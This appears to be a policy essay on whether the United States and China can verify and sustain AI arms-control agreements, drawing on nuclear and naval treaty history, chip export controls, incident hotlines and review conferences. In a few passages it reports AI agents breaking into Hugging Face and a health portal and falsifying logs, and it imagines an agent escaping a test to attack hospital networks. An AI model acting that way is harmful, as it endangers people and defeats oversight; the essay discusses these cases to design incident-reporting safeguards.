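Monitoring must be good enough to satisfy this condition, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. It must also meet a security requirement by not revealing so much that the watching state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement. If no level of openness meets both requirements, the two states cannot reach an agreement. If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

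In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers limited large warships through the Washington and London naval treaties but reached no such agreement on aircraft or armies. The naval treaties had no inspections, since a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it in the dockyard. A factory could switch from civilian planes to bombers, so France wanted inspections. Britain resisted, partly because inspectors would have revealed its military weakness, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", and made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

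By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes and had nothing left to hide, but it kept obstructing inspectors' visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that guarded him. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to contact plotters. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq would have accepted full inspections and avoided the 2003 invasion if inspections had not put Saddam at risk. That may be too confident, because the United States wanted Saddam gone and might not have settled for disarming him.

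The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited their missiles in the SALT I accords of 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites, which allowed each side to count the other's silos. Satellites could not reliably track the smaller, mobile missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that their own government could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. They later proposed access to only one production plant, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones made there.

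The INF case supports the theory, but it also shows how much depends on political judgement. After Mikhail Gorbachev took power, the Soviet leadership came to believe that its generals were protecting their own incompetence more than any vital secret. The change of leader may therefore explain the treaty just as well as the new inspection plan does. Coe and Vaynman also point out that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This figure shows how much was at stake, but not how often fear of inspectors prevented a deal.

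Open societies should find agreement easier, because outsiders can already see much of what goes on in them. During the Cold War, the more open United States favoured inspections and the Soviet Union resisted them. China may have similar reasons to resist now. Visits to a privately owned data centre should be less of a security risk than visits to a missile base, but only if the company does no secret work for the army or the intelligence services. A neutral inspector could report only whether each side was complying, provided that both sides trusted it not to leak anything else. Chinese officials have reason to doubt that it would keep their secrets, because the CIA used the Iraq inspections to gather intelligence.

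### Why AI is a hard case

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make this conflict between openness and security worst. Nearly all military technology has some civilian use, so they look at two features that differ between technologies. The first is how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one, based on how it looks, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it. The second is how widely armies and businesses use the technology, because an inspector who examines a widely used technology may also learn about many other weapons and products.

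They applied these tests to 24 technologies. Some changed category over time, which produced 29 episodes.

| Technology | Examples | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart, few uses | Long-range rockets after 1970 | 2 | 2 |
| Hard to tell apart, few uses | Nuclear technology | 6 | 3 |
| Easy to tell apart, many uses | Warships, aircraft | 16 | 16, including 3 in which victors imposed the limits |
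| Hard to tell apart, many uses | Cyber weapons, recent drones | 5 | 1, without verification |

Nuclear plants are hard to classify as civilian or military because the same equipment can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb. But the plants have few links to the rest of an army or economy, so states could accept intrusive inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they did not mention any military risk beyond the civil nuclear programme.

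Anti-satellite weapons were harder to control, and three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In the late 1970s Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans had no good way to prove it was harmless. Inspections might have helped, but the Reagan administration feared they would expose other military and civilian secrets.

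Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the same "dead zone". The difference between a military and a civilian system may lie in code that outsiders cannot read, and the same methods may be used in weapons, logistics and commercial products. They conclude that these problems will obstruct controls on military AI even if the two sides become equal in strength and agree that limits would help them.

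There are reasons to doubt such a firm forecast. The study's 24 technologies did not include AI, and it left out technologies that only improve other weapons, which is much of what AI does. The categories also leave room for judgement. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical weapons and modern biological weapons the same scores, since both have few military uses and many civilian ones, and the two kinds of use are hard to tell apart. Yet they group chemical weapons with nuclear technology and biological weapons with cyber weapons, which matches how negotiations over each turned out. They find strong support for their theory in 23 episodes, moderate support in one, neutral evidence in five and contrary evidence in none.

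The forecast is also about military applications. Inspectors checking a limit on the largest training runs would count chips and would not need to tell a model's uses apart. Their inspections could still expose secrets, since the same data centre may serve a bank and an intelligence agency.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states try to limit what others do with such technologies instead of what they possess. Governments can often see the effects of an action without inspecting the machine that caused it, but they can respond only after the damage is done.

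### Rivals who do not want the same thing

Both theories assume that an agreement would leave each side better off. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, denies this for the United States and its adversaries. He thinks meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its adversaries want to upset it. Coe and Vaynman would reply that a state's ambitions do not matter if the other side detects cheating at once and responds. But their reply works only if both governments prefer an agreement to an open race. A government that expected to win the race, and valued victory more than the savings from restraint, would not sign however good the inspections were.

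States do not need identical aims to reach an agreement. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three aims of arms control negotiations: disarmament, stability and advantage. He argues that policymakers have often pursued several of these at once, and finds all three in the Nixon administration's approach to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. American officials could likewise want an AI agreement because it would reduce the danger of accidents and because it would slow China, although the second motive would make it harder to persuade China to agree.

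Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, also thinks researchers should ask why adversaries negotiate at all before asking how they could enforce an agreement. Domestic politics is one possible answer. Coe and Vaynman think domestic politics matters mainly because states refuse inspections thorough enough to satisfy the other side's hawks. Their explanation fits the Cold War reasonably well, but a politician may also oppose a verifiable deal because voters dislike the other country.

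An AI race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly lacks a basis for restraint that some nuclear agreements had, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an American national security website. Those agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and that neither could escape the other's weapons.

In the game, detection must be better when the payoff from racing alone is larger. If that payoff is 12 instead of 5, cheating yields 12 − 10d on average, where d is the chance of detection. Deterring cheating then requires d to be at least 0.8, without counting any inspection costs. A government's willingness to sign therefore depends heavily on whether it believes that an AI lead could become permanent. Russia and the United States each knew that the other could still retaliate, so small violations were less alarming than they might be under an AI agreement.

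### A close race

This reasoning fits McGuire's argument that the narrow gap between the two countries discourages limits. A country that expects to draw level may value an open race at more than the 2 assigned to it in the game. If it values the race at more than 4, it will refuse mutual restraint even with perfect and costless inspection. Two governments can both be this hopeful, though at least one must be wrong. Vaynman and Volpe see similar behaviour with nuclear weapons, where China seems unwilling to consider limits until it catches up.

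The size of the American lead in AI depends on what one measures. According to the UN's scientific panel, the United States has about five times China's share of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Chinese products are much closer to American ones than that ratio suggests. Chinese leaders can therefore conclude from the products that they are catching up, while American officials can conclude from the chips that they can keep their lead.

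Chinese companies also do some of their computing abroad. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites data from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, suggesting that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. If so, the gap depends partly on American policy, and Chinese leaders cannot be sure how long their companies will keep up.

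### Chip controls as an obstacle and a bargaining chip

On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to stop remote access to American AI chips from countries under American arms embargoes, including China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule restricts chip sales to data centres abroad that serve these countries. Exporters need a licence if a data centre, or several linked ones, will provide companies from these countries with computing power above a set limit. The limit equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

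This would hurt frontier developers far more than small ones. If each chip averages 40 per cent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, 750 chips perform 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that rate, they could do as much computing as went into DeepSeek-V3 in about 116 days, but a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of diversion. American companies don't need these licences if they report what they do. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War*, and computing for commercial recommendation systems is excluded.

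Singh gives 19 November as the starting date, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, observes that Trump often threatens or punishes China over technology before such meetings, which makes the rule look like a bargaining tactic. But Reuters also says the Commerce Department was rushing to appear tough after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling, so the timing may have had more to do with pressure in Washington than with the meeting.

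Controls can help an agreement if China believes the United States would relax them in return for limits. Suppose they reduce the value of an open race to China from 2 to 1 and change nothing else. Cheating is then worth 5 − 4d to China, where d is the chance of detection, and a 1/4 chance is enough to deter it, down from 1/3. If the controls stay in force after China signs, however, restraint may be worth only 3 to China, and the required chance rises to 1/2. The controls can therefore make China more or less willing to agree, depending on whether the United States offers to relax them afterwards.

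Washington has made no such public offer, and Greer said that chip controls were not on the agenda of the September AI talks. Keeping the two subjects apart makes sense, because a dispute over chips could otherwise hold up an exchange on biological weapons tests. But it also takes something China wants out of the negotiation. If the United States ever asks China to accept a limit that requires some sacrifice, Washington will probably have to negotiate over chip controls.

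Controls may also make verification harder. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies built their latest models with Nvidia chips that American law bars from export to China. If he is right, these four would have to admit how they got the chips under any treaty that required companies to declare them. An amnesty for existing chips might solve this, though American politicians would probably see it as a reward for smuggling. However, the new rule makes data centres investigate who owns their customers, which would produce records that inspectors could use.

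### Politics at home and trust between two presidents

The Commerce Department says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule. Bessent's Treasury, which leads the AI talks with China, therefore also helped tighten the controls that China objects to. In principle, this would let him trade concessions on the controls for concessions in the talks. It could also lead Chinese officials to suspect that the safety talks serve the same purpose as the controls.

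Trump has stronger domestic political reasons to seek a farm deal than an AI limit. His party lost seats in the November midterm elections, including in farming states. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told The Straits Times that farm sales were easier to advance than AI or chips. Farmers notice when China orders soybeans, but few voters would notice that a dangerous training run had not taken place. A president who limits American companies also gives his opponents an easy way to attack him.

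Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told the newspaper that the two leaders' warmth was meant to protect the relationship from this kind of pressure. He also warned that anti-China feeling could return in Washington. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a limit on AI would have to last much longer.

The game shows why an expected end date matters. Suppose cheating is always discovered, but only after a year. A state that cheats gets 5 in that year and 2 in each later year, while an honest state gets 4 every year. If s is the chance that the two countries' dealings continue from one year to the next, a state does at least as well by staying honest only if s is at least 1/3. If inspections lower the honest state's payoff by 1 each year, s must be at least 2/3. A government that expects the next president to abandon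 the agreement has less to lose by cheating now.

### What American and Chinese documents have in common

Shared concerns among officials and companies might outlast two presidents. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for such concerns in 44 documents collected in April 2024. These included laws, policies, company white papers and papers announcing new models, mostly from 2023 or later. Bilingual researchers read them line by line and marked each passage about a type of risk or a way of governing AI. Two of them then separately rated the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

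They found that the two countries' documents overlapped at least moderately on every major category of risk except privacy, where the overlap was weak. Documents from both countries included concerns about unreliable systems and about users who know too little about the AI they use, as well as support for consulting a wide range of groups on governance. The reliability finding supports MacCarthy and Schonander's idea of comparing tests for unreliable systems. The weak overlap on privacy suggests that a privacy clause would be among the harder rights commitments to negotiate.

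The study has several limits. It used about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, and the American company papers came from only three developers: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Siddiqui and colleagues did not formally measure how often their coders agreed. They also finished before Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, one of their main American sources, so some of the overlap they found may be with a policy that no longer exists.

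Even if the finding of overlap is accurate, it does not predict an agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players know they would do better if both held back than if both raced, and they race anyway. The strong overlap on transparency concerns what a company tells its users, which is much less sensitive than what a government shows to foreign inspectors. The study is more useful for choosing topics to discuss than for predicting which limits either state would accept.

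### Shocks and the test ban of 1963

A frightening accident can change how much governments value racing. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face and an Australian health portal in 2026 made loss of control easier to imagine. If Chinese and American leaders came to value racing alone at 3 instead of 5, they could hold back without inspectors, as long as they had enough confidence in each other.

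The breaches could also have the opposite effect. A Chinese general might mainly notice that American agents could break into well-known systems, and ask for agents that could do the same. Mythos similarly gave Chinese officials a reason to talk and another reason to catch up.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave the United States and the Soviet Union a much greater shock. On 5 August 1963, they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. But in 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze. Fear had made them willing to negotiate, but each still needed a way to check that the other was complying.

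The United States and the Soviet Union had spent years trying to ban all nuclear tests. The main difficulty was small underground explosions, which instruments could not always distinguish from earthquakes. By early 1963 the Americans were asking for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Moscow, which regarded inspectors as spies, was offering no more than three. The negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty. It needed no inspections because an explosion in the open air spreads radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far away.

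In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the two sides chose a limit each could monitor on its own. They also restricted an action without requiring anyone to give up a weapon, as Vaynman and Volpe recommend for AI. The treaty reduced fallout but did not stop the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, with nearly all the later tests underground.

France and China refused to join the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. France had tested its first bomb in 1960 and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974. China denounced the treaty as a fraud that protected the existing nuclear powers, exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and continued atmospheric tests until 1980. Both were behind the leading nuclear powers and wanted to run tests that those powers had already done. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used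 arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance, so China's complaint had some basis.

The closest equivalent for AI would be a rule about acts that other countries can see, such as a promise not to start AI-driven attacks on infrastructure, which MIRI's researchers suggest as an early step. The victim would notice the damage without having to inspect anyone's data centre. Identifying the culprit would be harder than in 1963, because an attacker can work through other people's computers and falsify logs, as the Hugging Face agents did. A government could also blame a company or a criminal, so the rule would have to make states responsible for attacks launched from their territory.

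Such a rule would do little about a dangerous model that never left the laboratory. But a cap on training might keep China in second place, while Beijing could accept this rule and still try to catch up. Under the test ban, China would have had to stop before it had a bomb.

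## Legal form, incident channels and review conferences

The day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told reporters that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not explain what the guardrails would be, and nobody has announced when officials will negotiate them. If the two governments write a text, they will have to choose its legal form and decide how to warn each other in an emergency and how to keep the text up to date.

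### What a binding promise adds

American lawyers use the word "treaty" more narrowly than international lawyers do. In American constitutional law, it means only an agreement that the president ratifies after two-thirds of the Senate consents (American Society of International Law, *International Agreements and U.S. Law*). A president can also make an executive agreement, which binds the country without that vote (Mulligan 2023, *International Law and Agreements*, Congressional Research Service). The Moscow–Washington hotline agreement of 1963 and the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 both took effect on the day the two sides signed them.

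The Senate route is much harder. The Senate approved New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, in 2010 with 71 votes, six more than it needed, but it had rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. An American statute restricts the easier route by barring the executive from agreeing to limit the country's armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way, except by treaty or with legislation from Congress. An incident channel would not raise this problem, but a cap on training might if lawyers decided that frontier AI counted as an armament. In China the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, and it does not overrule the Communist Party's leaders, so Chinese negotiators have more reason to worry about the other side's legislature than American negotiators do.

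Even a ratified treaty may need further laws before it affects companies. For example, a US president can promise to tell China about AI accidents, but that promise alone does not require private laboratories to report them to the US government.

Negotiators also have to decide which states, or how many, must ratify a treaty before it enters into force. The test-ban treaty requires ratification by all 44 states on a list. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, so it has never taken effect. After the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, which the Soviet Union admitted only after Swedish instruments had detected the radiation, governments negotiated a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It needed only three states to join, and it was in force by October. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five. A treaty capping AI training would need both the United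 States and China, since neither would accept a cap alone, but an agreement on reporting accidents could start with whichever states were ready.

Most arms control treaties let a state leave if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires three months' notice, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty required six. Notice gives the other side time to prepare, but at the speeds assumed earlier for hidden clusters, 100,000 chips could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run within a month of the treaty's end. MIRI's draft would require a departing state to disable its large clusters first, though a government that had decided to race might refuse.

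If a state seriously breaches a two-party treaty, international law allows the other to suspend or end it. The injured state may also demand reparation and take proportionate countermeasures. It probably couldn't get a court ruling, because neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. It would most likely respond by dropping its own restraint, which it could also do under a political commitment. The main advantage of a binding text is that a new president inherits it and has to withdraw openly, but could abandon a predecessor's political commitment without announcing it.

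### Quick promises and deep ones

Supporters of non-binding texts value their speed. Biden and Xi needed no legislature to approve their statement on nuclear weapons. A government that is still unsure how dangerous frontier AI is can join such a text without binding itself legally, so more states are likely to take part. But these texts require less of the states that join, because few governments would admit inspectors or give up a military advantage in return for a promise that a rival could abandon at any time.

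In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned against taking good compliance as a sign of success. They argued that states often keep their agreements because the agreements require little that the states would not have done anyway. The loose version of the Shenzhen understanding, which requires almost nothing of either army, is open to this criticism. An incident channel requires slightly more, because without one an official who learned of an embarrassing accident would probably not tell a rival.

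Legal form is a poor guide to whether states comply with an agreement. The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly violated it. The United States never ratified the 1979 SALT II treaty, yet both superpowers largely observed its missile limits for years. They could count each other's missile silos by satellite, but could not see what scientists were growing in a laboratory that way. A government choosing between a treaty and a declaration on AI should therefore care at least as much about which violations it will be able to detect.

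The choice may not matter for now. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, welcomed the September dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He might tolerate a two-party executive agreement, since it would not create a global regulator. MacCarthy and Schonander oppose any bargaining in the dialogue but would accept a commitment by the two countries to contact each other between meetings when something urgent happens.

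### The Moscow–Washington hotline

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) describes how slow diplomacy was when the Cuban missile crisis began. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, had to hand his cables to a telegraph company's messenger and hope that the man went straight back to the office. Eight months after the crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line.

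The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) consists of three short paragraphs and a technical annex. Each government had to keep its end of the line working and deliver messages promptly to its leader. The annex specified a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as backup. Moscow would write in Russian and Washington in English. The annex also covered printers, spare parts, coding tapes and who would pay for which stretch of cable. Each government had to name an agency to run its end.

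The negotiators did not define "emergency". The Americans had argued in December 1962 that listing every situation in advance was neither necessary nor desirable. Leaving the term undefined worked because the hotline connected two leaders, who could decide what was urgent. An AI channel would depend on companies and junior officials, who would need a rule for when to report.

During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, Washington used the hotline to explain its fleet's movements in the Mediterranean to Moscow. The two governments used it again during the 1973 war, and they modernised it three times. An article in War on the Rocks reports dozens of uses and quotes Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, who in 1983 called the link "invaluable in major crises". Ruhl is more cautious, noting that most of the messages remain classified and that nobody can know whether a crisis would have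 ended worse without the hotline.

A hotline does not guarantee honest answers. When Jimmy Carter used the hotline to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, although Soviet forces had just killed the head of that government. Carter told the American public that Brezhnev was not telling the truth.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

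In the late 1960s American and Soviet warships bumped into each other, and pilots flew threateningly close to the other side's ships. The Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules for these encounters. According to the Federation of American Scientists, ships had to avoid collisions, stay out of the other fleet's formations and signal their manoeuvres, and neither side could simulate attacks. Each side had to give three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft. Naval attachés in the two capitals passed on information about incidents, and the navies met every year to review the agreement. Their first meeting led to a protocol in 1973 that extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships.

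In 1980 the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow on 12 May. Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan, and in April the Americans had accused Soviet forces of repeatedly breaking the rules around the USS Harlan County, a ship sent to watch an exercise in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes how a legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, talked officials out of a postponement. He argued that Moscow might treat it as a breach and demand new negotiations, and that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. The American delegation went to Moscow, where Soviet officers kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The Americans declined the more lavish social events.

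US Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at the annual meeting, "those practices stopped". The Americans in turn changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. In 1985 Lehman said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. He was praising his own service's agreement and gave no yearly figures, and Soviet captains may have grown more careful for other reasons. But the changes in procedure on both sides are good evidence that the two navies did more than exchange complaints at the meetings.

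The agreement excluded encounters between submarines because the United States insisted on it, according to the encyclopedia article *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. It also did not end dangerous flying. The U.S. Naval Institute records that in April 2016 two Russian attack aircraft made low, close passes over an American destroyer in the Baltic.

### Why Chinese officials have left calls unanswered

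The United States and China set up a hotline between their leaders in 1998 and a defence telephone link in 2008. American calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, add in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that China left the defence link dormant during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon incident of 2023. The defence link apparently worked at least once, in 2020, when General Mark Milley reportedly used it to assure his Chinese counterpart that the United States was not about to attack.

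Chinese officials have a reason for being reluctant to answer crisis calls. A commentary on China-US Focus criticizes Washington for stressing how to manage a crisis after it has begun, when Beijing wants the United States not to provoke one. On this view, answering the calls makes it safer for American forces to keep doing what China objects to. The International Crisis Group likewise finds that the two countries have unequal interests in reducing risk.

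Accidents in AI laboratories may suit a hotline better, because either country could cause or suffer from one. Elmgren and Koh think a roughly equal sense of danger is the best protection against one side demanding concessions for taking part. But if an American intelligence agency lost control of an AI agent it had sent into Chinese networks, Beijing would see the same problem as with the surveillance plane.

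Politics also interrupts narrow, technical talks. In 1998 the United States and China signed a Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which borrowed many provisions from Incidents at Sea, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. It also has annual meetings, and both sides keep the details confidential so that officers can speak freely. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that China suspended the meetings after Pelosi's visit and that they resumed in April 2024. The gap lasted twenty months, whereas the American and Soviet navies met less than five months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

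The meetings have since become regular. Officers met in Shanghai in the same week as the Shenzhen summit and reviewed a year's compliance with the rules for encounters in the air and at sea, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, use the maritime talks as the model for a standing AI body that would define incidents, share information routinely, set notification procedures and discuss each incident afterwards. They are right that such talks can last when both sides find them useful, but the interruption shows that an AI channel might also be cut off when it was most needed.

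### How an AI incident channel would work

If an autonomous agent escaped from a test in California and started breaking into Chinese hospital networks, several people would have to relay a warning before a Chinese engineer could act on it.

1. **The company tells its own government.** A law would have to require this, set a deadline and name the office to call. Without one, the company's lawyers might advise silence. Elmgren and Koh think that both countries' reporting systems are underdeveloped but that the two governments should start building the channel anyway, because waiting for mature systems could take too long.
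2. **Officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to report abroad.** They would compare it with a threshold that the two governments had agreed in advance.
3. **A named office contacts its counterpart.** Technical staff on both sides would need to be available at any hour.
4. **The two offices exchange a limited set of facts.** These might include when the incident began, which systems it had affected, how the agent behaved and what had slowed it down.
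5. **Leaders step in if the danger is great.** Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach them quickly.

The threshold for using an incident channel is the hardest part to write. Paul Triolo suggested to VOA that one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm. Elmgren and Koh propose a broader definition, covering any event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and demands an urgent, large-scale response. The table applies the three suggestions to invented cases, and some of the answers are judgement calls.

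| Event | Triolo's trigger | Chan's focus | Elmgren and Koh's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into a foreign software company and alter its logs | Report | Probably no report | Unclear |
| An accidental AI cyberattack shuts a foreign hospital | Report | Report | Report |
| Criminals steal a frontier model and spread copies | No report | No report until harm follows | Report |
| A model in use slowly becomes less reliable | No report | No report | No report |

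A low threshold could overwhelm officials with reports of minor break-ins, and a high one could delay the call until the hospital had already shut. The governments could instead send a routine written notice of any unauthorised entry and call immediately when lives were at risk. Routine notices would also give the staff practice, which is why Elmgren and Koh want regular non-emergency exchanges.

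Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department could run the American end of the channel, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models for the government. The State Department already hosts a centre that exchanges nuclear notifications. China's Foreign Ministry could run the Chinese end with similar help from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI there. They prefer civilian offices because political shocks tend to disrupt military channels first. The existing defence link also needs 48 hours' notice to arrange a call, which is far too long when an AI agent is still spreading. They do not suggest Bessent's Treasury, which leads the talks. As of 17 November, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November,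 but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Secrets are hard to protect because the details that make a warning useful may also make it dangerous to share. If American officials explain which software flaw the agent is exploiting, Chinese hospitals can fix it, but Chinese intelligence can use it elsewhere. The Americans could instead describe a temporary defence, such as disconnecting one type of server, and reveal the flaw once a repair was ready. Elmgren and Koh would keep intelligence and questions of blame out of the channel. That would make it easier for an embarrassed government to call, though the government receiving the call would still want to know who was responsible. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

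The channel could also carry advance notice of planned activities. In 1971 Washington and Moscow agreed to warn each other about accidents with nuclear weapons and about some planned missile launches. Ruhl suggests adding similar notice of major AI training runs or new military AI systems. This would be more demanding for the two governments, because it would involve companies' confidential training schedules and secret military plans.

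### What review conferences do

An incident channel deals with a single emergency, while at a review conference the parties examine whether the whole agreement is working. They can question each other's compliance, interpret unclear articles and change technical limits. If the text allows it, they can also extend the agreement or let it end. A fixed conference date also helps outsiders such as campaigners and smaller states, because they know when governments will have to answer questions. Critics of Soviet repression used the follow-up meetings to the Helsinki Final Act in this way.

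The NPT's 1995 conference was unusually powerful because the treaty, in force since 1970, required its parties to decide after 25 years whether to keep it indefinitely or only for a further fixed period. States without nuclear weapons could therefore threaten the nuclear powers with a short extension, and they agreed to make the treaty permanent in return for stronger reviews, a set of disarmament goals, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Many of them have since complained that the nuclear powers did not keep their side of the bargain, but they can no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse.

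Later conferences have had much less effect. The parties must approve a final document unanimously, and they last did so in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). In 2015 the United States blocked a text over a plan for a conference on the Middle East zone promised in 1995. In 2022 Russia objected to passages on its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station.

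The 2026 NPT review conference in New York ended on 22 May after four weeks, the third in a row to fail. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, according to diplomats quoted in Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The conference president, Do Hung Viet, did not put the eight-page draft to the meeting. Negotiators had already removed from the draft concerns about North Korea and a direct call for Washington and Moscow to replace New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

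The treaty remains in force because its duties do not depend on a final document. But Viet called the result "disastrous for this regime". *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that disputes over disarmament and proliferation were still unresolved six months later. Goodman (2026) concludes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the conferences cannot ignore regional issues but should not focus on them. An AI review between Washington and Beijing could fail in the same way over Taiwan or chip controls. The two governments could reduce this risk by voting on each subject separately, so that a dispute over chips would not stop them from updating the list of reportable incidents.

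The Biological Weapons Convention shows how little a review can achieve if nobody can check the facts. It took effect in 1975 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but its parties created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped write it, yet within a few years of signing had built up a secret programme employing tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Americans raised the outbreak in March 1980, during the convention's first review conference, and the Soviet government blamed infected meat. The conference ended with an agreed declaration, and the programme continued until after Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

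In 1986 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange information every year on high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. The exchange was not legally binding, and for decades fewer than half of them took part in most years. Talks on a binding inspection system collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose military and commercial secrets. An AI agreement that relied on companies' reports without any means of checking them would have the same weakness.

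### How the missile treaties ended

The ABM Treaty of 1972 had no expiry date. George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the United States withdrew six months later. He did not seek Senate approval or accuse Russia of a violation. He wanted defences against smaller states such as North Korea, which had tested a long-range missile in 1998. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, a paper from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, also names the spread of nuclear weapons to new states as the first blow to the post-Cold War system. A two-party AI agreement could fail for the same reason if a third country began to catch up.

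The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile and complaining that China, which had never joined, was free to build as many missiles of the banned types as it liked. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, as planned, so no inspectors were in place to settle the dispute over Russia's missile.

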